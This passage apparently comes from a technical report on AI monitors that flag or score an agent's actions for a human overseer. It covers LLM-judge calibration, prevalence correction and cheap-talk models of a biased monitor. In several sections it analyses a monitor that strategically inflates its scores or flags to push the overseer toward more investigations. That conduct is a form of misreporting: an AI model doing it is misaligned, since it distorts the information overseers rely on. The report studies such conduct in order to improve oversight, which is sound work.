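Scores that look identical may still differ slightly. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) used the probability that each judge model assigned to answering "yes" as its score, rather than a number the model wrote down. Between 68% and 96% of these probabilities lay close to 0 or 1, where they would look identical on a dashboard. The judges nevertheless produced between 137 and 1,686 distinct values, depending on the model and the dataset, so many scores were exactly tied, but in much smaller groups than the dashboard would suggest. A strictly increasing correction can spread the distinct values out again, though the tiny differences between them may not mean anything. *TrustJudge* (2025) explains why a written score contains less information. A model that writes 4 may have been quite sure of a 4 or torn between a 3 and a 5, and the written score doesn't show which.

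Correction can also create ties. As *proxymate* notes, a correction curve that never falls but is flat in places gives the same value to scores that used to differ, and some popular fitting methods produce such curves. A correction fitted on one scoring scale may also not work on another. *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) changed only the range of numbers that judges could use. Compared with a five-point scale, 14% of scores moved by more than 10 points out of 100, and 6% by more than 20.

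### How well subtracting an offset works

In theory, an overseer can fully correct for a bias that is a known, constant offset. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) tested how well this works on real scores. Twelve language models, mostly older ones by now, graded 977 Brazilian practice essays that already had human scores, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Essay grading isn't monitoring, but both involve a graded judgement and a pass mark at which someone acts.

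On average, the most lenient grader scored essays 30 points above the human scores, and the harshest scored them 189 points below. Yet the two correlated about equally well with the human scores (0.50 and 0.53), so someone choosing a grader by correlation would have missed the difference in severity. Sunkavalli registered the plan for this part of the audit before collecting data, but tested corrections later and labels that test exploratory.

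For that test, Sunkavalli estimated each grader's average offset from a few human-scored essays, called anchors, and subtracted it from the grader's scores on other essays. Before correction, the typical error (the root-mean-square difference from the human score) was 191 points. It fell to 167 with 10 anchors, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. Ten anchors achieved more than three-quarters of the improvement that 100 did, but even 100 left most of the error in place. A correction that could also stretch or compress the scores reduced the error to 154. A more flexible correction, which matched the whole distribution of scores, did worse (178) because it fitted the quirks of the anchors.

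The remaining disagreement is mostly about which essays are better, and no offset can correct that. Part of it probably comes from errors in the human scores, which online correction services provided.

With the pass mark at 600, Amazon's Nova Lite, one of the harshest graders, wrongly failed 56% of all essays and wrongly passed 1%. After correction with 100 anchors, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%. The correction more than halved the total error, but 26% of essays still got the wrong result.

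The offset wasn't always constant, either. Graders seemed too generous to weak essays and too harsh on strong ones, but errors in the human scores alone would produce some of that pattern. Sunkavalli therefore checked four sets of English essays in which each essay had two independent human scores, using one score to sort the essays by quality and the other to measure the graders' offsets. The pattern remained in two sets, was absent in one and was reversed in the last. Where it holds, subtracting a single number overcorrects some essays and undercorrects others.

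Model updates undid the correction. All five version changes that Sunkavalli examined shifted the scores. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the same essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5, and Nova 2 Lite graded them 125 points higher than Nova Lite. A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 and kept its old offset would have wrongly concluded that its pupils' writing had declined sharply. Estimating a new offset from 100 anchors removed the false decline. Rescoring a fixed set of 20 essays would reveal four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest shift, 19 points, would take about 100 essays.

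### Overall rates

A monitor that only flags gives the overseer no score to adjust, but the overseer can still correct the total. The correction uses two shares of correctly classified cases. The sensitivity rate is the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags, and specificity is the share of harmless cases that it leaves alone. (Unlike d′, both depend on where the threshold lies.) Flags come partly from harmful cases and partly from harmless ones:

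flag rate = true rate × sensitivity rate + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity rate + specificity − 1).

Rogan and Gladen introduced this correction for medical screening in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language models that judge other models' answers.

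Suppose a monitor flags 90% of harmful actions, doesn't flag 95% of harmless ones, and has flagged 6.7% of everything an agent did. The true rate of harmful actions is (0.067 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.017 / 0.85, or 2%. Out of 10,000 actions, 200 are harmful and the monitor flags 180 of them, along with 490 of the 9,800 harmless ones. The overseer now knows the number of harmful actions almost exactly. But each flagged action still has only a 27% chance of being harmful (180 out of 670), and the overseer can't tell from the flag alone which ones are.

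When harm is rare, a small error in the assumed specificity can badly distort even the estimated total. If the specificity were really 94%, the same 6.7% of flags would imply a true rate of 0.8%, and at 93% the estimate would be negative. An equally plausible error in sensitivity matters much less, since 80% instead of 90% would move the estimate only from 2% to 2.3%. *When Bayes goes bad* (2026) shows that in disease surveys, too, nearly all the difference between the observed rate and the true one comes from specificity when prevalence is low.

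A Covid-19 survey from April 2020 shows how a correction can fail when the false alarm rate is estimated from a small sample. Researchers tested 3,330 people in Santa Clara County, California, for antibodies, and 50 tests, or 1.5%, were positive. After adjusting for who had taken part, they reported that between 2.5% and 4.2% of the county had been infected. They estimated the test's specificity from 401 samples without antibodies, of which 399 correctly tested negative. Two errors in 401 suggest a false alarm rate of 0.5%, but the true rate could be high enough to explain all 50 positives. In *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, Gelman and Carpenter (2020) accounted for this uncertainty and got an interval of 0 to 1.8% for the share infected, before any adjustment for who took part.

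Lee and colleagues give a formula for this kind of uncertainty. In the example with a 2% true rate, an overseer who measured specificity on 100 harmless actions would know the true rate only to within about five percentage points either way, which is too imprecise to be useful. Testing 1,000 harmless actions would narrow the margin to 1.6 points, and narrowing it to half a point would take about 10,000. Measuring sensitivity takes far fewer actions, and 100 harmful ones would be plenty.

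An overseer with that many human labels might not need the monitor at all. People could check about 3,000 random actions and count the harmful ones, which would give the true rate to within the same half a percentage point. Lee and colleagues derive the conditions under which the corrected estimate beats simple human counting, and a 2% rate with this monitor doesn't meet them. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two answers is better, met them either, though one did on an easier benchmark.

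An advantage of the correction is that the overseer can reuse it. A human count applies only to the period it covers, while the two error rates stay useful as long as the monitor's behavior on harmful cases and on harmless cases doesn't change. Lee and colleagues show that the estimate stays unbiased even if the base rate changes after the error rates are measured. An overseer can therefore measure them on a set where half the cases are harmful and apply them to one where 2% are. It couldn't do the same with the share of flags that are correct, because that share depends on the base rate.

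Pinterest uses a system of this kind. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how a language model labels a daily sample of posts to estimate how often users see forbidden material. If one view in a thousand is a violation, a false alarm rate of 0.1% means about half of the apparent violations are false. The Pinterest team therefore writes its prompts mainly to keep false alarms down. It normally publishes the uncorrected figure and applies the correction once the false alarm rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate. Sudden rises are suspect until someone has rechecked them, because at such low rates labelling errors mostly push the figure up.

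### Single flags

Most overseers want to know which cases to investigate, and knowing the monitor's bias helps very little with that. Take the eager monitor from the earlier example, with d′ = 2 and 1% of actions harmful. Its false alarm rate is 50%, compared with 16% at the overseer's own threshold. The overseer could bring the rate down to 16% by investigating a random 32% of the flags, but this would also discard 68% of the harmful cases the monitor had caught.

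The overseer has the opposite problem with the reluctant monitor and could add random checks. If the overseer investigates every flag and a random 14% of unflagged actions, its false alarm rate rises from 2.3% to 16%. The last column shows the total error, with each error weighted by how serious the overseer considers it, scaled so that the total at the overseer's own threshold is 1.

| What the overseer investigates | False alarm rate | Harmful cases caught | Weighted errors |
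|---|---|---|---|
| Flags at its own threshold | 16% | 84% | 1 |
| All of the eager monitor's flags | 50% | 98% | 1.6 |
| A random 32% of those flags | 16% | 31% | 2.7 |
| All of the reluctant monitor's flags | 2.3% | 50% | 1.6 |
| Those flags and 14% of the rest | 16% | 57% | 1.9 |

Both repairs give the overseer the false alarm rate it wanted but leave it worse off than if it had just acted on the flags. This overseer considers an action worth investigating if it has more than a 1% chance of being harmful. The eager monitor's flags are correct 2% of the time, so every flag the overseer discards was worth investigating. The actions that the reluctant monitor leaves unflagged have a 0.5% chance of being harmful, so checking them at random isn't worthwhile except to count misses. Thinning makes sense only for an overseer that doesn't have the capacity to investigate every flag.

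The ROC curve shows why. It plots the share of harmful cases caught (vertical axis) against the false alarm rate (horizontal axis) at every threshold. The curve runs from the bottom left corner, where the monitor flags nothing, to the top right, where it flags everything, and bulges upward in between. A monitor that reports only flags gives its overseer one point on the curve. From there, dropping flags at random moves the overseer along a straight line toward the bottom left corner, and adding random checks moves the overseer along a straight line toward the top right. Both lines lie below the curve. At a false alarm rate of 16%, a monitor with its threshold set for that rate catches 84% of harmful cases, compared with 31% for the eager monitor with flags dropped and 57% for the reluctant monitor with random checks added.

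No rule based only on the monitor's yes-or-no output can do better than those lines. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, wanted to adjust already trained classifiers, such as ones that approve loans, so that their error rates would match across groups of people. They proved that any rule based on a yes-or-no output, even one that uses coin flips, lands inside a four-sided figure. Its corners are acting on nothing, acting on everything, following the output and doing the opposite of the output. With access to the full score, the overseer could pick any point on the curve. *FROC* (2024), which also adjusts classifiers for fairness, notes that processing the scores afterwards can reach points below the curve but not above it.

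By a general rule of information theory, processing a report, randomly or otherwise, can't make it more informative about the case. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, studied when one source of evidence is at least as good as another for every decision. When there are only two possibilities, such as harmful and harmless, the comparison depends only on which rates of misses and false alarms each source can achieve. A score is at least as good as a flag based on it, because an overseer can compute the flag from the score but not the reverse. Neither the eager nor the reluctant monitor's flag is better for every overseer, since each catches more harmful cases than the other at some false alarm rates.

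The rule applies only to what the overseer does with the report itself, and the overseer may know other things about the case. In the example where the monitor flags 90% of harmful actions and 5% of harmless ones, a flag multiplies the odds of harm by 18 (0.90 / 0.05). If 2% of actions are harmful, a flagged action has the 27% chance of being harmful given earlier. If the overseer also knows that 10% of actions involving payments are harmful but only 0.2% of documentation edits are, and the monitor's error rates are the same for both, then a flagged payment has a 67% chance of being harmful and a flagged documentation edit 3.5%. The overseer can tell some flags apart by using knowledge that didn't come from the monitor.

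## What is lost when monitor and overseer disagree about the cost of a false alarm?

The corrections described so far depend on the bias staying constant. Suppose instead that the monitor strategically adjusts its scores so that every case with more than a 0.4 chance of being harmful gets investigated, while the overseer wants to investigate only cases above 0.6. If the overseer investigates every score above 0.6, the monitor will give a case with a 0.45 chance of being harmful a score of 0.61. The overseer eventually notices that cases scored 0.61 are harmful less than 61% of the time and raises the threshold to 0.8, so the monitor gives the same case 0.81. The overseer still ends up investigating every case with a true probability above 0.4.

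Economists call such reports cheap talk because sending them carries no penalty and nobody can check them before the decision. In the simplest version, the overseer has no evidence except the report and can only investigate a case or leave it alone. We can then calculate exactly how much information reaches the overseer.

### Why only one distinction survives

The monitor observes p, the probability that a case is harmful, and can send any message, such as a flag, a number or a memo. Its training or instructions make it report as if each false alarm had cost aF and each miss had cost aM, which gives it a threshold of t = aF / (aF + aM). The overseer's costs, cF and cM, give a different threshold. Each side has access to the other's costs and to how common each value of p is.

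Every message leads the overseer to investigate with some probability r, which is 1 if it always investigates after that message, 0 if it never does, and something in between if it tosses a coin. The monitor's expected cost from sending the message is

r × (1 − p) × aF + (1 − r) × p × aM,

which rearranges to

p × aM + r × (aF + aM) × (t − p).

The first term is the same for every message. The second falls as r rises if p is above t, and rises with r if p is below t. So the monitor does best to send the message most likely to bring an investigation when p is above t, and the message least likely to when p is below t. The distance between p and t affects how much is at stake for the monitor, but not which message it sends. With a threshold of 0.4, the monitor sends the same message for a case at 0.41 as for a case at 0.99.

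The overseer can therefore respond in only two ways, and the response switches at t. A larger vocabulary doesn't change this, because the monitor's words can carry extra detail only if that detail doesn't affect the overseer's decision. If "likely" and "certain" came to mean probabilities on opposite sides of the overseer's threshold, the overseer would respond to them differently, so the monitor would call every case above t "certain".

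The overseer therefore receives only two messages, a flag or no flag. It can investigate only the flagged cases, or it can respond the same way to both messages, which amounts to ignoring the monitor. It can't change the threshold at which the monitor flags a case. This argument holds however the overseer chooses its responses, so announcing a discounting rule in advance doesn't help either.

Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Cheap Talk*, prove a more general result for a listener with two possible actions. In the outcome that is best for the adviser, either the adviser recommends the action it prefers and the listener obeys, or the listener learns nothing useful. Two messages are always enough to achieve this outcome. With many actions and many possible states of the world, however, even approximating the adviser's best outcome is NP-hard (intractable for large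 problems). Kellner and Le Quement, in *Modes of ambiguous communication*, define bias much as this report does, as a difference in how two parties weigh two kinds of error. In their basic model too, if the adviser's message influences the decision, the decision follows the adviser's threshold, except in one borderline case.

There is always another stable outcome in which the overseer ignores every report and the monitor, having no influence, reports at random. Letterie and Swank (1997), in *Learning and signalling by advisor selection*, give a reason to set this outcome aside. The adviser does better to give advice properly if there is even a tiny chance that the listener will follow it.

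### The size of the loss

Suppose every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally common, and the overseer's loss is 3 for a false alarm and 2 for a miss. The overseer's threshold is then 3 / (3 + 2) = 0.6. Without a monitor, it would investigate nothing, because the average case has only a 0.5 chance of being harmful, and it would lose 2 × 0.5 = 1 per case on average. With a monitor that shared its threshold, it would lose an average of 0.6 per case.

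Now give it an eager monitor with a threshold of t. The two disagree only about cases between t and 0.6, which the overseer ends up investigating although it would rather not. Investigating such a case costs 3(1 − p) and leaving it alone costs 2p, so the waste is 3 − 5p, or 5 × (0.6 − p). The waste is largest for a case right at the monitor's threshold and shrinks steadily to nothing at 0.6. Adding it up gives the area of a triangle with base 0.6 − t and height 5 × (0.6 − t):

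loss = (cF + cM) × (t − 0.6)² / 2.

| Monitor's threshold | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cases flagged | 80% | 60% | 40% | 20% |
| Average chance of harm in flagged cases | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Average chance of harm in unflagged cases | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Overseer's cost per case if it follows the flags | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Loss from the disagreement | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

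The loss grows with the square of the gap, so small disagreements matter little. With a monitor threshold of 0.5, the overseer loses only 0.025 per case, and with a threshold of 0.4 it loses four times as much. At 0.2 the loss reaches 0.4, the full value of a perfectly matched monitor. Flagged cases then have an average probability of exactly 0.6, so the overseer does equally well by following the flags or ignoring them. Below 0.2 the average drops under 0.6, and a rational overseer ignores the alarms.

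Extreme eagerness to raise alarms is therefore self-defeating. Take a monitor with a threshold of 0.1, which assigns a loss of 9 to a miss and 1 to a false alarm. The overseer ignores its flags and investigates nothing, so the average loss, by the monitor's own weights, is 4.5 per case. If the monitor could bind itself to flag only cases above a threshold slightly higher than 0.2, the overseer would follow its flags and that loss would drop to about 0.5. But a promise isn't enough, because the monitor would still do better by flagging a case at 0.15, and the overseer knows this. Babichenko and colleagues treat this ability to commit as the basic difference between cheap talk and Bayesian persuasion, a related theory in which the adviser can bind itself to a reporting policy.

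The formula also covers reluctant monitors. With a monitor whose threshold is 0.8, the overseer loses 0.1 per case, the same as with one at 0.4, but the loss now comes from cases between 0.6 and 0.8 that go uninvestigated. This overseer never has reason to ignore a reluctant monitor, because flagged cases always average more than 0.8 and unflagged ones never average more than 0.5. It is therefore right to investigate the flagged cases and leave the rest. The monitor becomes worthless only at a threshold of 1, where it flags nothing.

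The asymmetry comes from what the overseer would do without a monitor. The average case is at 0.5, so an overseer with a threshold of 0.4 would investigate everything. This overseer has the opposite problem. It can always use an eager monitor's reports, but once a reluctant monitor's threshold passes 0.8, the unflagged cases average more than 0.4, and the overseer would investigate them too.

Whether the monitor's threshold is too low or too high for the overseer, the overseer can't recover the order of cases within the flagged or unflagged pool. When the monitor's threshold is 0.4, a third of the flags are for cases between 0.4 and 0.6, which the overseer would rather skip but can't pick out. Losing the order of the unflagged cases does no harm here, because the overseer would leave all of them alone anyway. Losing the order of cases above 0.6 is also harmless, unless the overseer has to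 choose which to investigate first.

Investigating only a random share of an eager monitor's flags doesn't make it flag less. If the overseer investigates half of them, r for a flag in the monitor's cost formula drops from 1 to 0.5. This halves what the monitor gains from a flag but doesn't change whether it gains, so it still flags every case above 0.4. Dropping flags at random is also as wasteful as it was with a fixed bias, and raises the overseer's cost from 0.7 to 0.85 per case. Skipping flags raises the overseer's cost except in Kellner and Le Quement's borderline case, where the average flagged case lies exactly on the overseer's threshold, as with the monitor at 0.2. The overseer's cost is then the same whatever share of the flags it investigates.

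A quota on flags is different because it forces the monitor to choose which cases to flag. Overseers also aren't limited to these two options if they can vary the strength of their response or have evidence of their own.

### When a report goes against the monitor's leaning

The table shows that a biased monitor's flag and its silence aren't equally informative. Before any report, the odds of harm are 1 to 1. A flag from the monitor at 0.2 raises them only to 3 to 2, while its silence lowers them to 1 to 9. With the monitor at 0.8, a flag raises the odds ninefold and silence barely changes them. An alarm from a monitor that raises alarms often is therefore weak evidence of harm, but a case that monitor lets pass is probably fine.

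In *The value of biased information* (1985), the political scientist Randall Calvert showed that under reasonable conditions, a rational decision maker with limited and imperfect advice should seek out advisers who share its leanings, even if biased advice is no easier to get and has no value in itself. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applies the argument to foreign policy. An unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can alert a leader to the dangers of a proposal in a way that a neutral adviser's recommendation can't. For example, if a hawkish cabinet member advises against a war, the plan probably has a serious flaw.

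Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, similarly finds that a mediator's warning is more credible when the mediator favors the side being warned. In 1982 the US Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, sent an envoy to warn Argentina's ruler that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. The warning was true, but Haig sympathized with Britain, and the Argentine ruler didn't believe it. In 1999 the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin went to Belgrade while NATO was bombing Serbia. Russia warned the Serbian leader to take the threat of a ground attack seriously, and he accepted NATO's terms. Kydd argues that this warning was credible because Russia was on Serbia's side and had no reason to exaggerate the threat. In the same model, even a neutral mediator lacks credibility if all it wants is peace, because it would give the same warning whether or not the threat was real. By the same reasoning,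 a monitor that is neutral toward an agent can still be a poor source of information if its training rewards it for every investigation it sets off.

Even an informative report has practical value only if it can change the overseer's decision. Silence from the monitor with a threshold of 0.2 changes the odds by a factor of nine, but that monitor is useless to the overseer with a threshold of 0.6, which would have left those cases alone anyway. An overseer with a threshold of 0.4, for which a false alarm costs 2 and a miss costs 3, would investigate every case without the monitor. The same monitor's silence lets it skip a fifth of those investigations. Nearly all of the skipped investigations would have been pointless, and skipping them saves an average of 0.3 per case.

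### Choosing a biased monitor

Among equally skilled monitors, an overseer in this model can still do no better than one that shares its threshold. Letterie and Swank's model has the same structure as the example above, and its best adviser has exactly the decision maker's leaning. Calvert's biased adviser is biased compared with a neutral party. Similarly, a monitor at 0.6 would look reluctant to raise alarms to someone who thinks both errors equally bad, but it has the ideal threshold for an overseer at 0.6.

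Often no such monitor is available, and then the direction of the bias matters. Suen (2004), in *The Self-Perpetuation of Biased Beliefs*, points out that someone already inclined toward one action gets little from an adviser who recommends the alternative on slight evidence. So an overseer that would otherwise let everything pass should beware of monitors that are very quick to raise alarms, and one that would otherwise investigate everything should beware of monitors that are very reluctant to. But Suen also notes that advice from like-minded advisers tends to reinforce what the listener already believed. An overseer that trusts its agent and picks a reluctant monitor will get few alarms, and may take a long time to discover that its trust was misplaced.

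*How Do People Choose Between Biased Information Sources?* (Charness, Oprea and Yuksel, 2018) shows that the right choice also depends on how a source is biased. Some sources are biased because they make false reports. Suppose 20% of cases are harmful and both kinds of error are equally bad. One monitor never flags a harmless case but misses half of the harmful ones, so an overseer who follows it is wrong 10% of the time. Another catches every harmful case but also flags half of the harmless ones. Only a third of its flags are correct, so the overseer does best to ignore them and is wrong 20% of the time, the same as with no monitor. In this example, the overseer does better with the first monitor, which is biased toward what the overseer already expects, that a case is harmless.

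The advice reverses for sources that never report anything false but sometimes report nothing. If a monitor sometimes proves that a case is harmful, sometimes proves that it is harmless, and otherwise reports nothing, an overseer who lets undecided cases pass gains nothing from the proofs of harmlessness, because it would have passed those cases anyway. It should therefore pick the monitor that exposes harm more often. Many participants in Charness and colleagues' experiment missed this distinction. Those who always chose the source that leaned toward their expectations were as common as those who chose correctly.

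Skill can also outweigh bias. Suppose an overseer with a threshold of 0.6 can choose between the eager monitor, which has a threshold of 0.4 and always observes p, and a monitor that has the right threshold but can't interpret some cases and stays silent on them. The loss per case is 0.7 with the eager monitor. With the matched monitor, it is 0.6 when the monitor can interpret the case and 1 when it can't, so the matched monitor is worse if it fails on more than a quarter of cases. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) studies a leader who can consult an aligned but less informed adviser, a better informed but more biased one, or both. Consulting both isn't always best, because if the informed adviser becomes more biased, the leader may have to drop the aligned one to keep the informed one truthful.

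With several monitors, lopsided errors can be an advantage. *Optimal Decisions of a Rational Agent in the Presence of Biased Information Providers* (2020) considers a reader who combines independent yes-or-no sources, and finds that the most biased sources lead to the fewest mistakes. For example, suppose harmful and harmless cases are equally common. If five monitors are each wrong about 10% of cases of either kind, a majority vote is wrong 0.86% of the time. Now suppose five monitors never miss a harmful case but each flag 20% of harmless ones. If any of them doesn't flag a case, it must be harmless, so the overseer errs only when all five flag a harmless case, which happens in 0.016% of cases. The advantage requires the monitors to have fixed error rates and to make their mistakes independently, and independence is a generous assumption for five monitors built on similar models.

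Finally, an overseer may need a flag to convince someone else. Letterie and Swank extend their model to a minister who needs parliament's approval, and find that if parliament is sceptical enough, the minister should choose an adviser closer to parliament's view. Suppose the overseer, whose threshold is 0.6, can investigate only with the consent of a director whose threshold is 0.85. Flags from a monitor with the same threshold as the overseer average 0.8, so the director always refuses and the monitor is useless. Flags from a monitor with a threshold slightly above 0.7 average just over 0.85, so the director consents, and the overseer loses only about 0.025 per case compared with deciding alone.

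### When harm is rare

Real cases aren't spread evenly between 0 and 1, because most of what an agent does is almost certainly harmless. This affects the loss formula, which has to weight each case between the two thresholds by how common such cases are. It also affects when the overseer starts ignoring alarms, which happens once the average flagged case falls below the overseer's threshold. The proof that only one cut survives doesn't depend on the spread.

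The overseer who considers a miss 99 times as bad as a false alarm has a threshold of 1%. When 1% of actions are harmful, the base rate equals that threshold. A flag from the earlier monitor with d′ = 2 then raises the probability of harm above the threshold, and the absence of a flag lowers it below, so this overseer always follows the monitor, however biased it is.

If the agent improves until only 0.1% of its actions are harmful, the eager monitor becomes useless. It treats a miss as about 730 times as bad as a false alarm, so it should now flag about 1,246 of every 10,000 actions, of which eight are harmful. Only 0.64% of its flags are then correct, which is below the overseer's 1% threshold. If each false alarm counts as 1 and each miss as 99, following these flags would produce a total loss of 1,435 per 10,000 actions, compared with 990 for no monitoring and 712 for a monitor with the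 overseer's threshold. The reluctant monitor catches only 12% of the harmful actions, but its total loss is 875 because it raises so few false alarms.

With a much worse agent, 10% of whose actions are harmful, the positions reverse. The actions that the reluctant monitor leaves unflagged still have a 1.6% chance of being harmful, which is above the overseer's threshold for investigating, so the overseer investigates everything. An eager monitor can therefore be worthless when harm is rarer than the threshold, and a reluctant one when harm is more common.

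These figures all assume that both sides know the base rate. Kellner and Le Quement mainly study the case where both sides know only a range for it and judge each option by its worst case within that range. Tossing a coin in doubtful cases is then a sensible hedge, and advice can influence the decision without fully implementing the adviser's preferred rule.

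## Do richer reports than a yes-or-no flag recover the loss?

The proof that a strategic monitor can convey only one distinction assumed that the overseer either investigates or does nothing. Many overseers have more choices. They can ignore a report, read the agent's log, pause the agent or shut it down, and a monitor can help them choose by reporting how severe a case is. For example, according to IT Brief UK, OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents reviews each session within 30 minutes of its end, gives suspicious cases a category and a severity level, and alerts staff.

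Graded responses let more information through because exaggerating too much can trigger a stronger response than the monitor prefers. When the overseer decides only whether to investigate, a monitor biased toward raising alarms gains by flagging every case above its threshold. With graded responses, a monitor that prefers slightly stronger responses than its overseer does gains nothing from having the agent shut down over a minor problem. This limits exaggeration but doesn't eliminate it.

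### Why the overseer can't subtract a known exaggeration

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out how much information a biased sender can convey. In the standard version of the model, the sender, here the monitor, observes a severity s, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and can send any message without penalty. The overseer then picks a response a on the same scale, where 0 might mean ignoring the case and 1 shutting the agent down. The overseer's loss is (a − s)², so its ideal response equals the severity. The monitor's loss is (a − s − b)², so its ideal response is higher than the overseer's by b. Both sides know b.

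As with a yes-or-no decision, correcting for the exaggeration only makes the monitor exaggerate more. If b is 0.1, the monitor's preferred response to a case with a severity of 0.5 is 0.6. It reports 0.6 if the overseer takes reports at face value and 0.7 if the overseer subtracts 0.1. Larger corrections raise the report further, until it reaches the top of the scale.

The same problem arises with reports that aren't numbers. Suppose the monitor and overseer had any code that let the overseer work out the exact severity of each case. The overseer would respond to the true severity, so the monitor could get its ideal response by sending the code for a case 0.1 more severe. The code would then no longer reveal the true severity. This happens for any b above zero, even though the overseer knows b exactly.

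Vaguer reports can still be informative, but the monitor's bias, b, limits how many different responses they can produce. Sobel (2007) explains why in *Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture notes. For any two responses the overseer gives to different reports, there is a severity s at which the monitor is indifferent between them. With squared losses, this happens where the monitor's ideal response, s + b, is exactly halfway between the two. Cases more severe than s never lead to the lower response. Since that response equals the average severity of the cases that lead to it, it can't be above s. It must therefore be at least b below the halfway point, and the higher response is equally far above it. Any two responses are thus at least 2b apart, so only a limited number can fit on a scale from 0 to 1.

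### Two reports at a bias of 0.1

In a stable outcome, the scale splits into ranges. The monitor reports only which range a case is in, and the overseer responds with the middle of that range. Consider a boundary at s, with a range of length ℓ below it and one of length ℓ′ above it. The two responses are s − ℓ/2 and s + ℓ′/2. The monitor must be indifferent between them at the boundary, which means that its ideal response is their average:

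s + b = s + (ℓ′ − ℓ) / 4,

and so

ℓ′ = ℓ + 4b.

Each range is 4b longer than the one below it. If there are N ranges and the shortest has length ℓ₁, the lengths add up to Nℓ₁ + 2bN(N − 1), which must equal 1. Since ℓ₁ has to be positive, N ranges can exist only if

2bN(N − 1) < 1.

With b = 0.1, the left side is 0.4 for two ranges and 1.2 for three, so the monitor can sustain at most two. They split at 0.3, giving lengths of 0.3 and 0.7. The overseer responds with 0.15 to the lower report and 0.65 to the upper one. At the split, the monitor's ideal response is 0.4, which is halfway between those two responses.

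The average squared error within a range is its length squared, divided by 12. Weighting each range's error by how often cases fall in that range gives the overseer an average loss of (0.3³ + 0.7³) / 12, or 0.0308. Without any report, the overseer would respond with 0.5 every time and have an average loss of 0.0833, and with full information it would lose nothing. Two vague reports therefore remove 63% of the loss, and the rest remains even if the overseer knows b exactly.

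A smaller bias allows finer reports. With a bias below 1/12, the monitor's reports can distinguish three ranges, and with a bias of 0.01 they can distinguish seven. At 0.25 or above, they can't convey anything. *Truthful AI Advisors* puts language models in the monitor's position and compares the number of distinctions they convey with the maximum number of ranges. A model that exceeds this maximum is revealing more than a strategic adviser would.

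The monitor loses from this too. Its average loss always equals the overseer's plus b², for a total of 0.0408 here. If it could commit to honest reports, the overseer would believe them and the monitor's loss would fall to 0.01. Exaggerating doesn't produce stronger responses on average, because the overseer's response to each report equals the average severity of the cases that lead to it. The responses therefore average 0.5 whatever the monitor does.

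### Which cases blur together

An eager monitor's longest range of cases sharing one report is at the top of the scale. With b = 0.1, a case at 0.35 and a case at 1 get the same report and the same response of 0.65, which is far too strong for the first and far too weak for the second. The pattern reverses for a reluctant monitor with b = −0.1, which separates the severe cases above 0.7 from the rest and gives all the milder ones the same report.

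*Strategic Communication with a Small Conflict of Interest* (Dilmé, 2022) explains that a monitor with an upward bias has no incentive to overstate a case only if reports about more severe cases are vaguer. For example, suppose the monitor's ideal response to a case at 0.25 is 0.35. The monitor reports the case honestly because the resulting response of 0.15 is 0.2 too low, while overstating it would bring a response of 0.65, which is 0.3 too high. If the overseer added a more detailed report meaning "between 0.3 and 0.5", it would respond to that report with 0.4, and the monitor would overstate the case at 0.25 to get that response.

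Many overseers most need detail at the top of the scale, where they choose between a pause and a shutdown. Squared loss treats an error of a given size as equally bad everywhere on the scale. If errors on severe cases matter more, an eager monitor is worse than the figure of 0.0308 suggests, and a monitor that understates everything might give the overseer more of the information it needs.

### What no conversation can recover

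Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009) proved in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* that there is a limit to how much an overseer can gain from a longer exchange with the monitor, or from having the monitor report to a neutral go-between that then recommends a response.

Two requirements produce the limit. The monitor must not gain by passing a case off as slightly more or less severe, which ties its loss at every severity to its loss at zero. And because the overseer remains free to do as it likes, its response to each recommendation must equal the average severity of the cases behind it. Together they fix the overseer's average loss at

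(b(1 − b) + M) / 3,

where M is the monitor's loss in the mildest possible case. In the example with two ranges, the mildest case brings a response of 0.15 when the monitor's ideal is 0.1, so M is 0.0025 and the formula gives 0.0308 again. Since M can't be negative, the overseer's loss can never fall below b(1 − b)/3. For b = 0.1, that floor is 0.03.

A go-between has to add noise to reach the floor. Goltsman and colleagues point out that passing on the reports or censoring them would achieve nothing, because the monitor could have done that itself. Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007) had already proposed a suitable scheme, and Goltsman and colleagues proved that no other beats it. Under their formulas for b = 0.1, the monitor tells the go-between the true severity. The go-between then recommends 0.1 for cases below 0.04, 0.18 for those between 0.04 and 0.32, and 0.66 for those above 0.32. In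 about one case in 126, picked at random, it instead recommends 0.1 whatever the monitor reported.

The random cases are wasteful on their own, but they keep the monitor from overstating mild cases. Without them, the cases behind the lowest recommendation would have an average severity of 0.02, so the overseer would respond with 0.02. The monitor would then overstate all of those cases to get a response of 0.18. The random cases include enough severe ones to raise the average to exactly 0.1, so the overseer is willing to respond with 0.1, which is the monitor's ideal response in the mildest case. This arrangement supports three distinctions, while plain talk could support only two.

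At this bias the gain is tiny, since the loss falls from 0.0308 to 0.03. The overseer doesn't need a go-between to get it, either. Goltsman and colleagues show that back-and-forth talk between the two sides can reach the floor whenever b is at most 1/8, using a two-round scheme by Krishna and Morgan. With b = 0.1 it works like this:

- The monitor reports whether the severity is above 0.2. If it is below, the overseer responds with 0.1.
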